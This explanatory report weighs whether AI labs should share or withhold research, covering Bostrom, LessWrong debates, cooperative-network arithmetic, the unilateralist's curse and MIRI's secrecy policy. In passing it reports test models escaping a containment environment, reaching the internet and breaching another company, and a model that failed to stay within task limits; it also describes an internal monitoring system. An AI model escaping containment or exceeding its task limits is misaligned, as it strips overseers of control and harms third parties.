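# Is AI Research Safer Shared or Secret? Cooperative Networks, Signalling and the Race Between Developers

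## What can be shared or kept secret in AI research

Organisations that develop artificial intelligence (AI) learn things their rivals would like to know, such as a better way to train a system or a reliable test of what it can do. Openness means making research findings, code, safety methods, capabilities or plans available outside the organisation that produced them. AI researchers have traditionally favoured openness, but some, including heads of leading companies, now believe future systems could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about whether sharing knowledge makes that more or less likely.

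Suppose a lab finds a training method that produces a more capable system with the same computers. It can publish the method for everyone, including developers who share nothing themselves (public release). It can tell chosen partners, perhaps only those who share their own findings in return (club sharing). Or it can keep the method secret and hold the advantage until someone else works it out. A secretive developer uses what others publish but keeps its own findings private, so it benefits from openness without giving up its own advantage.

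The choice to share or withhold a finding matters most at a frontier lab, a developer whose AI systems are among the most capable. It also depends on the kind of finding. The training method is capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm or escape human control.

A lab can share some of its research without publishing all of it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divided the decision into what a lab releases, when, and to whom. A lab might describe an idea but leave out the code, or hold a paper back for some months. Whittlestone and Ovadya also noted that few researchers or labs always published fully runnable systems, so complete openness was uncommon even in a field with strong norms of sharing.

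### The dimensions of openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that a developer can be more or less open about each of several things: its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, and goals and plans. Real developers choose which of these to share. As an extreme case of openness, Bostrom imagined a lab with webcams and microphones always on, so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

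The best-known case of open science is the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Rivals built on it, and Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* traces OpenAI's GPT models back to that paper. A company can also sell a program while keeping its source code secret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this with its programming assistant Claude Code until the full source leaked in spring 2026, as thezvi reported in the newsletter *AI #162*.

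Few companies are open about their training data. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only one of thirteen to describe its data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate it, and the only one to give parties such as auditors access to it.

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* is a good example of a safety technique. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. A rival could copy this system without learning how OpenAI makes its models more capable.

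A lab can also reveal its progress without revealing its methods. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. On a set of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

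Developers can also share their goals and plans. OpenAI did so in a post on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The company wrote that nobody is yet doing this without human involvement, and that it should not happen until it can be done safely (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, September 2026).

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, sorted these dimensions into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the make-up of ethics boards). She thought papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct working code from a paper. She also suggested that a lab could publish the code that defines a system's goal and withhold the code that makes the system good at reaching it, so the public could check the goal without being able to build the system. Her ranking may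 be out of date. By April 2026 AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code, according to News' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), and a reader with such a tool can presumably reconstruct code from a paper more easily.

### Findings and weights

Public arguments about "open" AI are often about sharing model weights rather than research. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model and adapt it. They are a finished product and do not include the methods the developer used to make them.

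By contrast, someone who receives a research finding still needs computers, data and time to use it, but they can combine it with other findings and may end up with something stronger than the original lab has.

Developers often share a model's weights but not their findings, or the reverse. Stanford HAI found that companies that release weights are more transparent on average, yet three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, disclose little about their practices. In February 2019, OpenAI published its research on the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full model for fear of malicious use. Arguments about sharing weights therefore apply only partly to whether labs should share findings.

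### Two dangers

Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems. One, which he called the control problem, is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. If a system is capable enough and does not do this, it might resist correction or cause irreversible harm. Small failures of this kind have already happened. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026 two models OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment built to contain them, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face.

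Bostrom's political problem is how to ensure that whoever gains power through AI uses it for the common good. Even an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants could let a company, a government or a small faction dominate everyone else.

A policy that reduces one of these dangers can make another worse. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2015 that the best defence was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have overwhelming power. This addresses the danger of domination but does little to prevent loss of control, because each additional developer at the frontier is another that might make a fatal mistake. Secrecy can make domination more likely. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that restricting publication, even to prevent misuse, could leave a few wealthy research groups and nations with disproportionate control over AI.

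### Race, lead and the cost of safety

Developers make these choices while in a race, a competition that rewards whoever finishes first. Each therefore has a reason to hurry or to cut safety. The prize may be commercial, or it may be the influence over the future that would come with the first very advanced system. A developer's lead is how much time it is ahead of the next developer.

A lead matters because safety can delay a system or make it run more slowly. Bostrom gave a hypothetical case of each. In one, a lab has a working system but needs six more months to design, build and test the means of controlling it. In the other, the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version. A lab with a rival close behind might have to give up first place to be careful, whereas one with a long lead could have time for pacing, which means slowing capability research so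 that safety can keep up. Bostrom feared that openness about science and code would shorten leads, and the case for secrecy rests largely on that fear.

Such drawbacks became real in 2026. In August, OpenAI reported that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In September, it decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its remit and having it persist at difficult tasks. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow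 its releases.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). This is the company's own estimate, and the gaps between the top American labs may well be shorter. If the estimate is roughly right, the leading labs could pause for two weeks and stay ahead of DeepSeek, but Bostrom's six months of control work would use up their whole lead.

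People in the industry reason in these terms. After OpenAI slowed down in August, an analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if it did not pause as well (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that by September many executives and researchers thought no company could safely slow the race alone, and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone.

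### From open publishing to partial secrecy

In 2016, when Bostrom was writing, most leading developers were fairly open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with code. This was partly self-interest, because researchers build reputations by publishing, and a company that forbade it would have found it harder to hire the best of them. OpenAI, then new, had named itself after openness, but it later became less open.

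Withholding GPT-2 was an early break with the custom, and many prominent researchers criticised it. One suggested that it was either futile or a way of creating hype. The engineer Chip Huyen thought a staged release would not help much because the work was too easy to replicate, though she said it might set a precedent. For some years the precedent looked weak. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, labs came to believe that they could responsibly release a model once they had tested it and added safeguards.

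In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, had tightened its publication rules and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the lab barred some papers outright, including ones that compared its Gemini models unfavourably with competitors. Much of this comes from unnamed current and former staff. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind says that the rules spare researchers wasted effort and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, since a lab may publish many papers and still hold back the few that a rival would most want.

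Companies are also publishing less documentation of their finished models. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in 2025 and followed it three weeks later with a six-page safety document, which the lawmakers called a breach of trust. The average score on Stanford HAI's index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may be an artefact of revised criteria and the addition of four companies that all scored in the bottom half. But specific lapses also contributed, such as Meta issuing no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

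The largest change in 2026 was that labs began to keep their strongest models to themselves, so judging the frontier by the products on sale now underestimates it. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to a limited group of organisations instead of the public, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August it disclosed "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger still. Staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. By November, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models at both OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones. One of them had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

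Some labs have become more open about risks and rates of progress. Pachocki published training figures of a kind that are normally trade secrets, and no comparable figures from other labs are available, as Hindustan Times noted in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and has shared nonpublic material with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. California and the European Union have passed laws that require some transparency about the risks of frontier AI, so part of this disclosure is now mandatory.

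In practice, a lab can also only disclose what it can measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models by February 2026, and that the company judged the models' capabilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees. In August, Anthropic reported that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

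People who want to reduce the danger from AI have proposed four different policies for labs. Some want developers to share their research in a large cooperative network that would leave secretive developers behind. Others want careful developers to keep their findings secret so that they have enough of a lead to slow down. A middle position is to share safety research and withhold capabilities research. The fourth proposal, total research transparency, would make all frontier AI research visible to everyone under an international agreement. The proposals' supporters disagree about five questions: whether sharing shows good intent; whether it speeds up or slows down the race; whether developers grow more careful when they know how far their rivals have got; whether labs can keep research secret at all, and who gains when they publish it; and whether outsiders find dangers that developers miss.

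## The case for a large network of developers who share

The idea that well-meaning developers should pool their research, and so outpace secretive ones, is older than most of today's frontier labs. Its fullest statement is a series of comments, apparently by Tim Tyler, posted around 2010 and 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI.

Tyler was answering people who expected unscrupulous developers to take whatever others published, add secret improvements and gain an advantage that honest developers could not match. Some wanted strict security. One commenter on *SIAI* (2011), a review of the finances of the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, urged organisations studying artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities) to guard their work as closely as laboratories guard the most dangerous pathogens. The reply,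 apparently also Tyler's, was that such secrecy would make partners suspect hidden motives and would slow well-meaning developers down. Its advice was "Don't cooperate with secretive non-sharers."

### The argument in steps

Taken together, the comments amount to this argument:

1. Developers will race to build machine intelligence whether or not they share code. The outcome to avoid is that an organisation with bad values gets far ahead and stays there.
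2. Well-meaning developers can pool their work. They then progress faster than any of them could alone, and their progress attracts more members.
3. Sharing is expensive, which makes it a believable sign of good intent. Members can therefore tell who belongs.
4. A developer that refuses to share looks selfish, so members give it no technical help.
5. The secretive developer can still use the code that the network has published, but this does not make up for the help it has lost. To get more, it would have to pose as a sharer, and to fool people it might first have to convince itself.
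6. Because many developers have the same knowledge, none of them gets far ahead of the rest.
7. If the people who run a shared project begin to abuse it, others can copy the code and carry on without them. Programmers call this forking.

Tyler also thought that secrecy would fail for most of the work. He thought about 80% of the technical problem was inductive inference, or learning patterns from data and using them to predict, and he expected every mobile device to contain some version of it. Language models, which learn by predicting the next token, fit his description fairly well, but leading labs have kept many details of their training private.

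The argument is mainly about Bostrom's political problem, the abuse of power gained through AI. Tyler thought a machine that works properly for somebody else was a greater risk than an accident. Another commenter in the same exchange was more afraid of well-meaning developers who make mistakes than of malicious developers. If that commenter was right, helping well-meaning developers finish first is not obviously an improvement, since they may cause the catastrophe.

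Leaving secretive developers behind is also in some tension with preventing anyone from getting far ahead, because a network that did the first would itself be ahead of everyone outside it. The two aims are compatible only if the network includes nearly everyone, or if its members would use their advantage well. A critic on LessWrong replied that open source would protect people only under four conditions, none of which he rated as more likely than not.

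### Other advocates of open development

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already made a similar case in *Open Source AI*, a paper from about 2007. He admitted that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design to build harmful systems, but argued that benign and competent people should outcompete them and then use their own AI systems to stop the harmful ones. He expected AI to improve gradually until it reached human level, which would give the public time to react. He thought democratic governments would then win a race based on an open design because they have more technological resources than any other institution. In his version, the advantage therefore comes more from public money and power than from sharing itself.

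Hibbard rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose details governments have kept secret, arguably to everyone's benefit. He argued that an elite has good reason not to use nuclear weapons, because it would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would only become more powerful.

By 2016, Hibbard was relying on enforcement as well as competition. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) argued that the first human-level systems would need so much computing power and contact with the world that a secret project would be hard to hide, and that governments under public pressure could find and stop it. Hibbard also wanted the best AI developers to refuse to work on secret projects, which is similar to Tyler's point about technical help but applied to recruitment. He cited Google DeepMind as a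 leading team that published its work. DeepMind has since tightened its publication rules, so researchers' preferences were evidently not enough to keep it publishing as openly.

OpenAI's founders based their case for sharing on access to AI rather than cooperation between developers. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a critical reply to their plan, quotes a 2015 interview in which Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, argued for wide access. Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, not controlled by one entity far more powerful than any human. In the longer extract in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, the interviewer asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman answered that he expected it to, but that it would be open source and "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google".

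The argument is that someone who misuses AI will face many other people with AI of their own. This requires the systems to be roughly equal in power, but it does not depend on developers recognising one another's good intentions. Sharing a program does not ensure equal power, since one person may run it on a laptop and another in a data centre. Hibbard favoured openness but doubted that the systems would be equal. He expected the cost of computing to limit the number of early human-level systems. Those systems would then earn money that their owners could spend on more intelligence, and latecomers would fall further behind.

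Giving everyone access to AI does not require a lab to share its research either. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote in a message quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that the "open" in OpenAI meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was acceptable not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI has since sold access to its models while keeping many of its methods private, which is close to what Sutskever described but very different from a research network.

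### Goertzel's case

Ben Goertzel, one of the people behind OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, made a broader argument in *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. One of the two complaints he was answering was that big companies would dominate AGI by buying any small group that made an important advance. Goertzel replied that some people would refuse to sell, either because they are already rich, like OpenAI's backers, or because they are idealists, like his own colleagues. If they made enough progress to start an open movement, it might outpace the companies. He offered the operating system Linux as an inexact precedent.

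This hope has fared poorly in the decade since. OpenAI joined the companies that withhold findings, and the most capable models now come from large firms with strong commercial reasons for secrecy.

The other complaint was that openness would hand AGI to bad people. Goertzel conceded that any particular finished system might be safer with a small, trustworthy group. But he thought that the way people develop a system affects what kind of system they get. An open project attracts a wide range of clever contributors, who have no shared commercial goal that might lead them to overlook a promising direction or a risk. He compared AGI to the core of an operating system, which is the kind of complex, technical work that open-source programmers have done well, while companies have done better at user interfaces. On this view, an open project would produce a better system than a closed group would,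 and nobody would own it.

The case for sharing depends heavily on what AGI turns out to be. Goertzel accepted that if it rests on one fairly simple trick, there is a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who know it. Secrecy is less useful if AGI comes from combining many components over years of work, because employees change jobs and take what they know with them, and outside contributors can improve parts of the system that no company would pay to develop.

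Goertzel then compared the chances of disaster when three kinds of group obtain AGI: malevolent ones, broadly benevolent ones, and ones with narrow commercial or military goals. He accepted that openness makes a disaster caused by a malevolent group more likely, but suspected that it makes one caused by the other groups less likely, because they would be working with a more robust system. Suppose openness raises the chance of a malevolent group obtaining AGI from 5% to 15%, and such a group would cause a disaster half the time. This adds five percentage points of risk, so openness would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from the other groups by more than that.

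Goertzel gave no estimates of his own and said he had no decisive argument. He claimed more firmly that his opponents had none either, because they assumed that an open project and a closed one would produce the same system. This is a fair criticism of the simplest case for secrecy, but it doesn't settle which effect is larger.

### Public release or a club?

Tyler's argument combines two forms of sharing. The network is a club in that it can punish secretive developers by withholding help, and perhaps findings. But it also publishes code that anyone can use, including developers outside the network, and the claims about balanced power and forking depend on this.

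Suppose that five developers share their research and a sixth keeps its own secret. Each makes ten findings a year, all of them different. If the five share only among themselves, each of them has 50 findings after a year and the sixth has 10. If they publish instead, the sixth can also use a fraction *a* of their 50 findings without help from the people who made them, which gives it a total of 10 + 50*a*.

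| Form of sharing | Findings held by each sharer | Findings held by the secretive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Club | 50 | 10 |
| Public release, *a* = 0.5 | 50 | 35 |
| Public release, *a* = 0.8 | 50 | 50 |
| Public release, *a* = 1 | 50 | 60 |

Under public release, the secretive developer trails only if *a* is below 1 − 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of sharers. The threshold is 0.8 for five sharers, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. This supports Tyler's preference for a large network, because with more sharers the secretive developer's private findings count for less and it must absorb a larger fraction of the sharers' work to keep up.

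The sum assumes that sharers can use everything they receive. If each member can use only a fraction *b* of the others' findings, it has 10 + 40*b*, and the outsider trails only if *a* is below 0.8*b*. When *a* and *b* are equal, the outsider is ahead, because it draws on five other developers and each member draws on only four. To stay ahead, members must therefore gain something from belonging that they could not get from the published work, such as advice from the people who did it. Once the network publishes its findings, the whole argument depends on the outsider's loss of technical help, which Tyler mentioned almost in passing.

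The secretive developer may also be larger than the others. If it makes 30 findings a year instead of 10, it trails the club only if *a* is below 0.4. If it makes 50, it is level with the club without access to the club's work, and ahead if the club publishes that work and it can use any of it. A network of small open projects would be in this position against one huge secretive lab, so the argument holds only if some of the largest developers join.

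Even when the outsider trails, it moves faster than it would alone. With *a* at 0.5, it gains 35 findings a year instead of 10. If the network then grows from five members to ten, the outsider's total rises to 60, although it falls from 70% of what each member has to 60%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the danger. The outsider's relative position should matter most to someone who fears that a bad actor will dominate everyone else. Someone who fears that a reckless developer will build a system it can't control should care mostly about how soon it can do so, and public release makes that sooner.

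A club avoids this problem as long as its findings don't leak. But outsiders cannot fork its projects, and a few members holding five times as many findings as anyone else looks a lot like the concentration of power that Tyler and OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent.

### What would hold a club together

A club also has to deal with members who take findings and hold back their own. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, examined a closely related problem, in which companies would prefer to develop AI carefully but are under pressure to hurry because their rivals might not be careful. They named five factors that make cooperation more likely. These factors also apply to sharing findings, and the five sharers can illustrate them.

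Shared Upside is a large gain for everyone when all cooperate. In the example, each member has 50 findings instead of 10. Shared Downside is a large loss for everyone when nobody cooperates. All five members then fall back to 10 findings, the same as the secretive developer. Low Exposure means that a developer loses little if it cooperates and the others do not. The club does badly on this factor, since a member that shares alone finishes the year with 10 findings while the other four have 20 each. Low Advantage means that a developer gains little by not cooperating when the others do. A member that withholds its findings while the other four share has 50, and they have 40 each. The remaining factor, High Trust, is confidence that the others will cooperate.

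A member has 50 findings whether or not it cheats by withholding its own, so cheating gains it only a lead over the others. A developer that cared only about its own progress would have no reason to cheat, but one in a race does, so the club is least stable when competition is fiercest. Askell and colleagues assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that it may not, because latecomers can build on the leader's research and learn from its experience of the market. If the advantage is weaker, a member gains less by cheating.

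The rules of a club can change these incentives. Members could exchange findings in small batches to limit what each risks at one time. They could also expel cheats. Suppose the member that withheld its findings is expelled after a year. At the end of the second year it has 60 findings, its earlier 50 plus 10 new ones of its own, while the four remaining members have 80 each. Expulsion is therefore a penalty if the race lasts long enough, but the cheat wins if the race ends in the first year. Askell and colleagues noted that AI development may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, which would make the threat of expulsion more effective.

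Members would first have to notice the cheating. A lab can share a steady stream of minor results and withhold the few that matter, which looks from outside like an unlucky year. DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers shows how easily a lab can do this. Two of the strategies that Askell and colleagues recommended might help. If companies collaborate on research and engineering problems, they make the findings together and no one can quietly withhold them. If they open more of their work to suitable oversight, an inspector could check what they have held back. Both would require much more trust than swapping papers does.

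Tyler divides developers into good guys and bad guys, which could make trust harder to build. To study a pessimistic case, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies seek only profit, but they warned that treating companies this way can make the assumption come true. A developer may also have a decent reason for secrecy, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A network that refused to deal with anyone who withheld work would have excluded OpenAI along with selfish developers.

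### Forking a project that goes wrong

Tyler took evidence that open projects stay honest from ordinary software. In 2010, developers of the office package OpenOffice feared that Oracle, its new owner, would exploit users, so they copied the code and continued the work as LibreOffice. Users of a closed program, by contrast, often have to accept whatever its owner gives them.

One critic argued that Tyler had cause and effect backwards. Makers of open-source software behave better, the critic said, because organisations inclined to abuse their users never open their code in the first place. If so, persuading a secretive lab to publish would not make it more ethical. Tyler replied that forking restrains owners whatever their character, since users who can leave are hard to exploit. LibreOffice supports his reply, because Oracle had taken over a project that was already open, so the developers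 did not need Oracle's goodwill to leave. But it is only one case, and the critic could still be right about why most open projects are well behaved.

The critic's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that forking helps people who need good software of their own but does not protect them from someone else running a dangerous AI system. Tyler answered that people with capable AI can anticipate attacks and build defences, and that they would be worse off if only the attacker had it. The OpenAI founders made the same argument, which is more convincing for attacks that can be resisted than for accidents that nobody can reverse.

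Goertzel also thought that a skilled and altruistic group could fork an open project and perfect its own version. But the group would need computing power as well as the code. Copying an office package costs almost nothing, whereas Hibbard expected the first human-level AI to require computing that only a few institutions could afford. If he was right, the organisations best able to fork a frontier project would be its rivals in the race, and ordinary users could leave only if one of those rivals offered them an alternative.

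## The case for secrecy

In the LessWrong exchange, a critic pointed out to Tyler that anyone who can copy the code of a nearly finished AGI, and has the computers to run it, can also switch it on. An organisation that keeps the code to itself is the only one deciding whether the safety measures are good enough to launch. Once it shares the code, many organisations make that decision separately, and some may first change the system's goals to suit themselves. The hastiest launches first, and the critic expected its AGI to win.

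The critic would have liked trustworthy outsiders to study the code in a controlled place from which they could not take a copy. Even that worried him, because a developer that reveals it has an AGI becomes a target for spies and attackers.

### Four conditions for openness to protect

The critic thought that openness would protect people only if four things were true, and he put a probability on each.

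| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI never reaches a point at which it improves itself explosively | 0.4 |
| Enforcement makes everyone share, so no bad organisation can add secret refinements to public code | 0.2 |
| Competing AI systems stay in a stable balance of power at every stage of their development | 0.05 |
| Nobody can make an AI system more powerful by accepting less stable goals | 0.5 |

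Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.002, or one chance in 500 that openness protects anyone. This assumes that the conditions are independent and that each is necessary.

The four conditions are probably not independent. A balance of power is easier to keep if no system improves explosively. If it is possible only then, its probability given no explosion is 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125, and the product rises to 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200. However closely the conditions are linked, their joint probability cannot exceed 0.05, the lowest of the four figures, so anyone who accepts the critic's numbers remains pessimistic.

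Tyler replied, in effect, that the conditions were not necessary. He assumed that machine intelligence would speed up its own creation, and he fully expected some organisations to keep their code secret. He was amazed that the critic put the chance of that as low as 0.8. He therefore thought at least one of the conditions would almost certainly fail, but he still favoured openness. He accepted that someone might win the race. In that case, he wanted the best possible lead-up to the victory, and he did not think trusting a secretive group would provide it.

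Tyler claimed that a corrupt organisation is less likely to end up in charge if developers share than if they don't. The critic's figures cannot refute this comparison, because they include no estimate of how often secrecy would protect people. If Tyler was right that openness can help despite explosive improvement and secretive rivals, the remaining two conditions give 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. That result is low mainly because of the 0.05 for a stable balance of power, which the critic gave without argument.

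### How shared knowledge shortens a lead

Bostrom gave a fuller explanation of why the hastiest developer might set the pace. Developers progress at different rates partly because they know different things. If they all have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can then work close to the frontier, and the gaps between them shrink.

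A developer with a small lead cannot stop for long without being overtaken. This matters because some safety work may depend on the details of the finished system and so have to wait until that system exists. Bostrom gives the example of a lab that needs six more months for its controls. If its nearest rival is nine months behind, the lab can do the work and still be three months ahead. If sharing has cut the lead to two months, the rival catches up while the lab still has four months of work left. The lab must then launch without proper controls or let someone else go first.

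A similar difficulty arises if a safe system performs worse than an unsafe one, but this handicap has no fixed end. The leader has to stay in front until somebody finds a control method that reduces performance less. Bostrom thought that a frontrunner with a large enough lead might also use the time to arrange global coordination that permanently prevents anyone from launching the unsafe version.

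The number of rivals matters as well as how close they are. Bostrom expected that, with enough teams, at least one would be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Larger groups of teams also find it harder to agree on restraint. The argument holds even if no developer is malicious, because one team that is less worried than the rest, or more afraid of losing, is enough.

Bostrom also worried that a general move towards openness would speed up capability research more than safety research. Safety researchers would probably publish much of their work anyway, and safety work may be harder to divide among many scattered contributors. He gave this worry less weight because he did not expect a little more openness to change the overall speed of AI development by much.

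He also doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as Tyler and OpenAI's founders hoped. Systems built from the same public code might all contain the same flaw. Even if they differed, their rivalry might not benefit people. Competition among modern humans did little for other hominid species. Attack may also be easier than defence. If advanced biotechnology made it cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism and very expensive to protect against one, each additional group with the technology would make a release more likely. The critic gave no such reasons for the figure of 0.05, though these reasons don't establish a figure that low.

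Openness also affects who is likely to finish first. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic, in which AI requires a certain number of key ideas and every researcher has the same chance of finding each one. Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any given idea within some period, and a group of ten has about a 63% chance. If AI needs three ideas and nobody shares, the group is roughly 290 times as likely as the individual to find them all. If others have already published two of the three, the group is less than seven times as likely as the individual to find the last one.

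Secrecy therefore favours large organisations whenever ideas are the main obstacle. This is an argument for secrecy if one fears a brilliant, unaccountable individual more than large companies, and an argument against it otherwise. If computing power is the main obstacle, a lone researcher has little chance of success even if research is shared.

Bostrom's judgement that a closer race is bad depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the people now alive die each year, and a superintelligent system might greatly reduce that rate. Someone who puts existing people first therefore has reason to want AI sooner, and may also welcome a close race because it makes a monopoly on the benefits less likely. For someone who cares equally about future generations, a permanent catastrophe is a much greater loss than a delay, so the ability to slow down matters more.

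Secrecy also protects the leading lab's advantage whether or not that lab is careful. The argument supports a particular lab's secrecy only if that lab would use the extra months for safety, and the lab is a poor judge of whether it would. Bostrom similarly argued that letting less conscientious outsiders into an altruistic group could dilute its focus on safety. He warned that most groups will probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are, so they can easily use this argument to rationalise secrecy.

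### When well-meaning developers act alone

Tyler's network is supposed to be safe because its members mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed why good intentions may not be enough in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They considered several agents who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a step that affects the others. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is optimal, because the most optimistic agent can act even if all the others decide against it. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

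Suppose that several labs have independently made the same finding, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each lab has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. With five labs, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and with ten it is about 65%, even though no lab is less careful. The same calculation applies when several labs have the code for a system that would do more harm than good if launched.

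The calculation assumes that the labs make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same misleading evidence, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay closer to 10%.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, which would discourage agents from acting alone. If the five labs agree to publish only when at least three of them are in favour, the chance of a harmful publication falls from 41% to just under 1%. But the labs cannot vote on a finding unless each knows that the others have it, so they must first share some information among themselves. The curse is a good reason to avoid hasty public release, but it gives much less support to complete secrecy and is compatible with sharing findings within a closed group of labs.

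### Sutskever's email

OpenAI's founders raised part of the case for secrecy within weeks of announcing their plan for open AI. Sutskever wrote to Musk about the danger of publishing everything, copying in Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder.

In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, Sutskever considered what could happen if AI went through a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise to abilities far beyond human ones, and if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI. An unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware could then use the published work, skip the safety work and build AI first. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk replied only "Yup", in an email that Internal Tech Emails dates to 2 January 2016.

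OpenAI later published the exchange as evidence that Musk had understood that its mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI, and the emails became a court document in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026. They show that the safety argument for secrecy dates almost from the beginning, before OpenAI had valuable products to protect. How much of its later secrecy was due to that argument is unclear from the emails, since a company with valuable findings would have commercial reasons to keep them secret anyway.

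Bostrom's danger arises whenever safety takes time and rivals are close, however quickly AI improves. Sutskever's scenario, by contrast, depends on a sudden takeoff and a bad actor who already has enormous computing power but lacks the ideas. Few such actors exist, and they can afford to hire their own researchers, so withholding the science would delay them more than stop them.

### MIRI's policy of not publishing by default

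The most thorough experiment with secrecy came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group formerly called the Singularity Institute. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal. It would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update*. MIRI was working on what it called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares thought that people did not yet understand concepts such as optimisation well enough to direct a powerful AI system at a chosen goal. But understanding them better might also help people to build more powerful systems.

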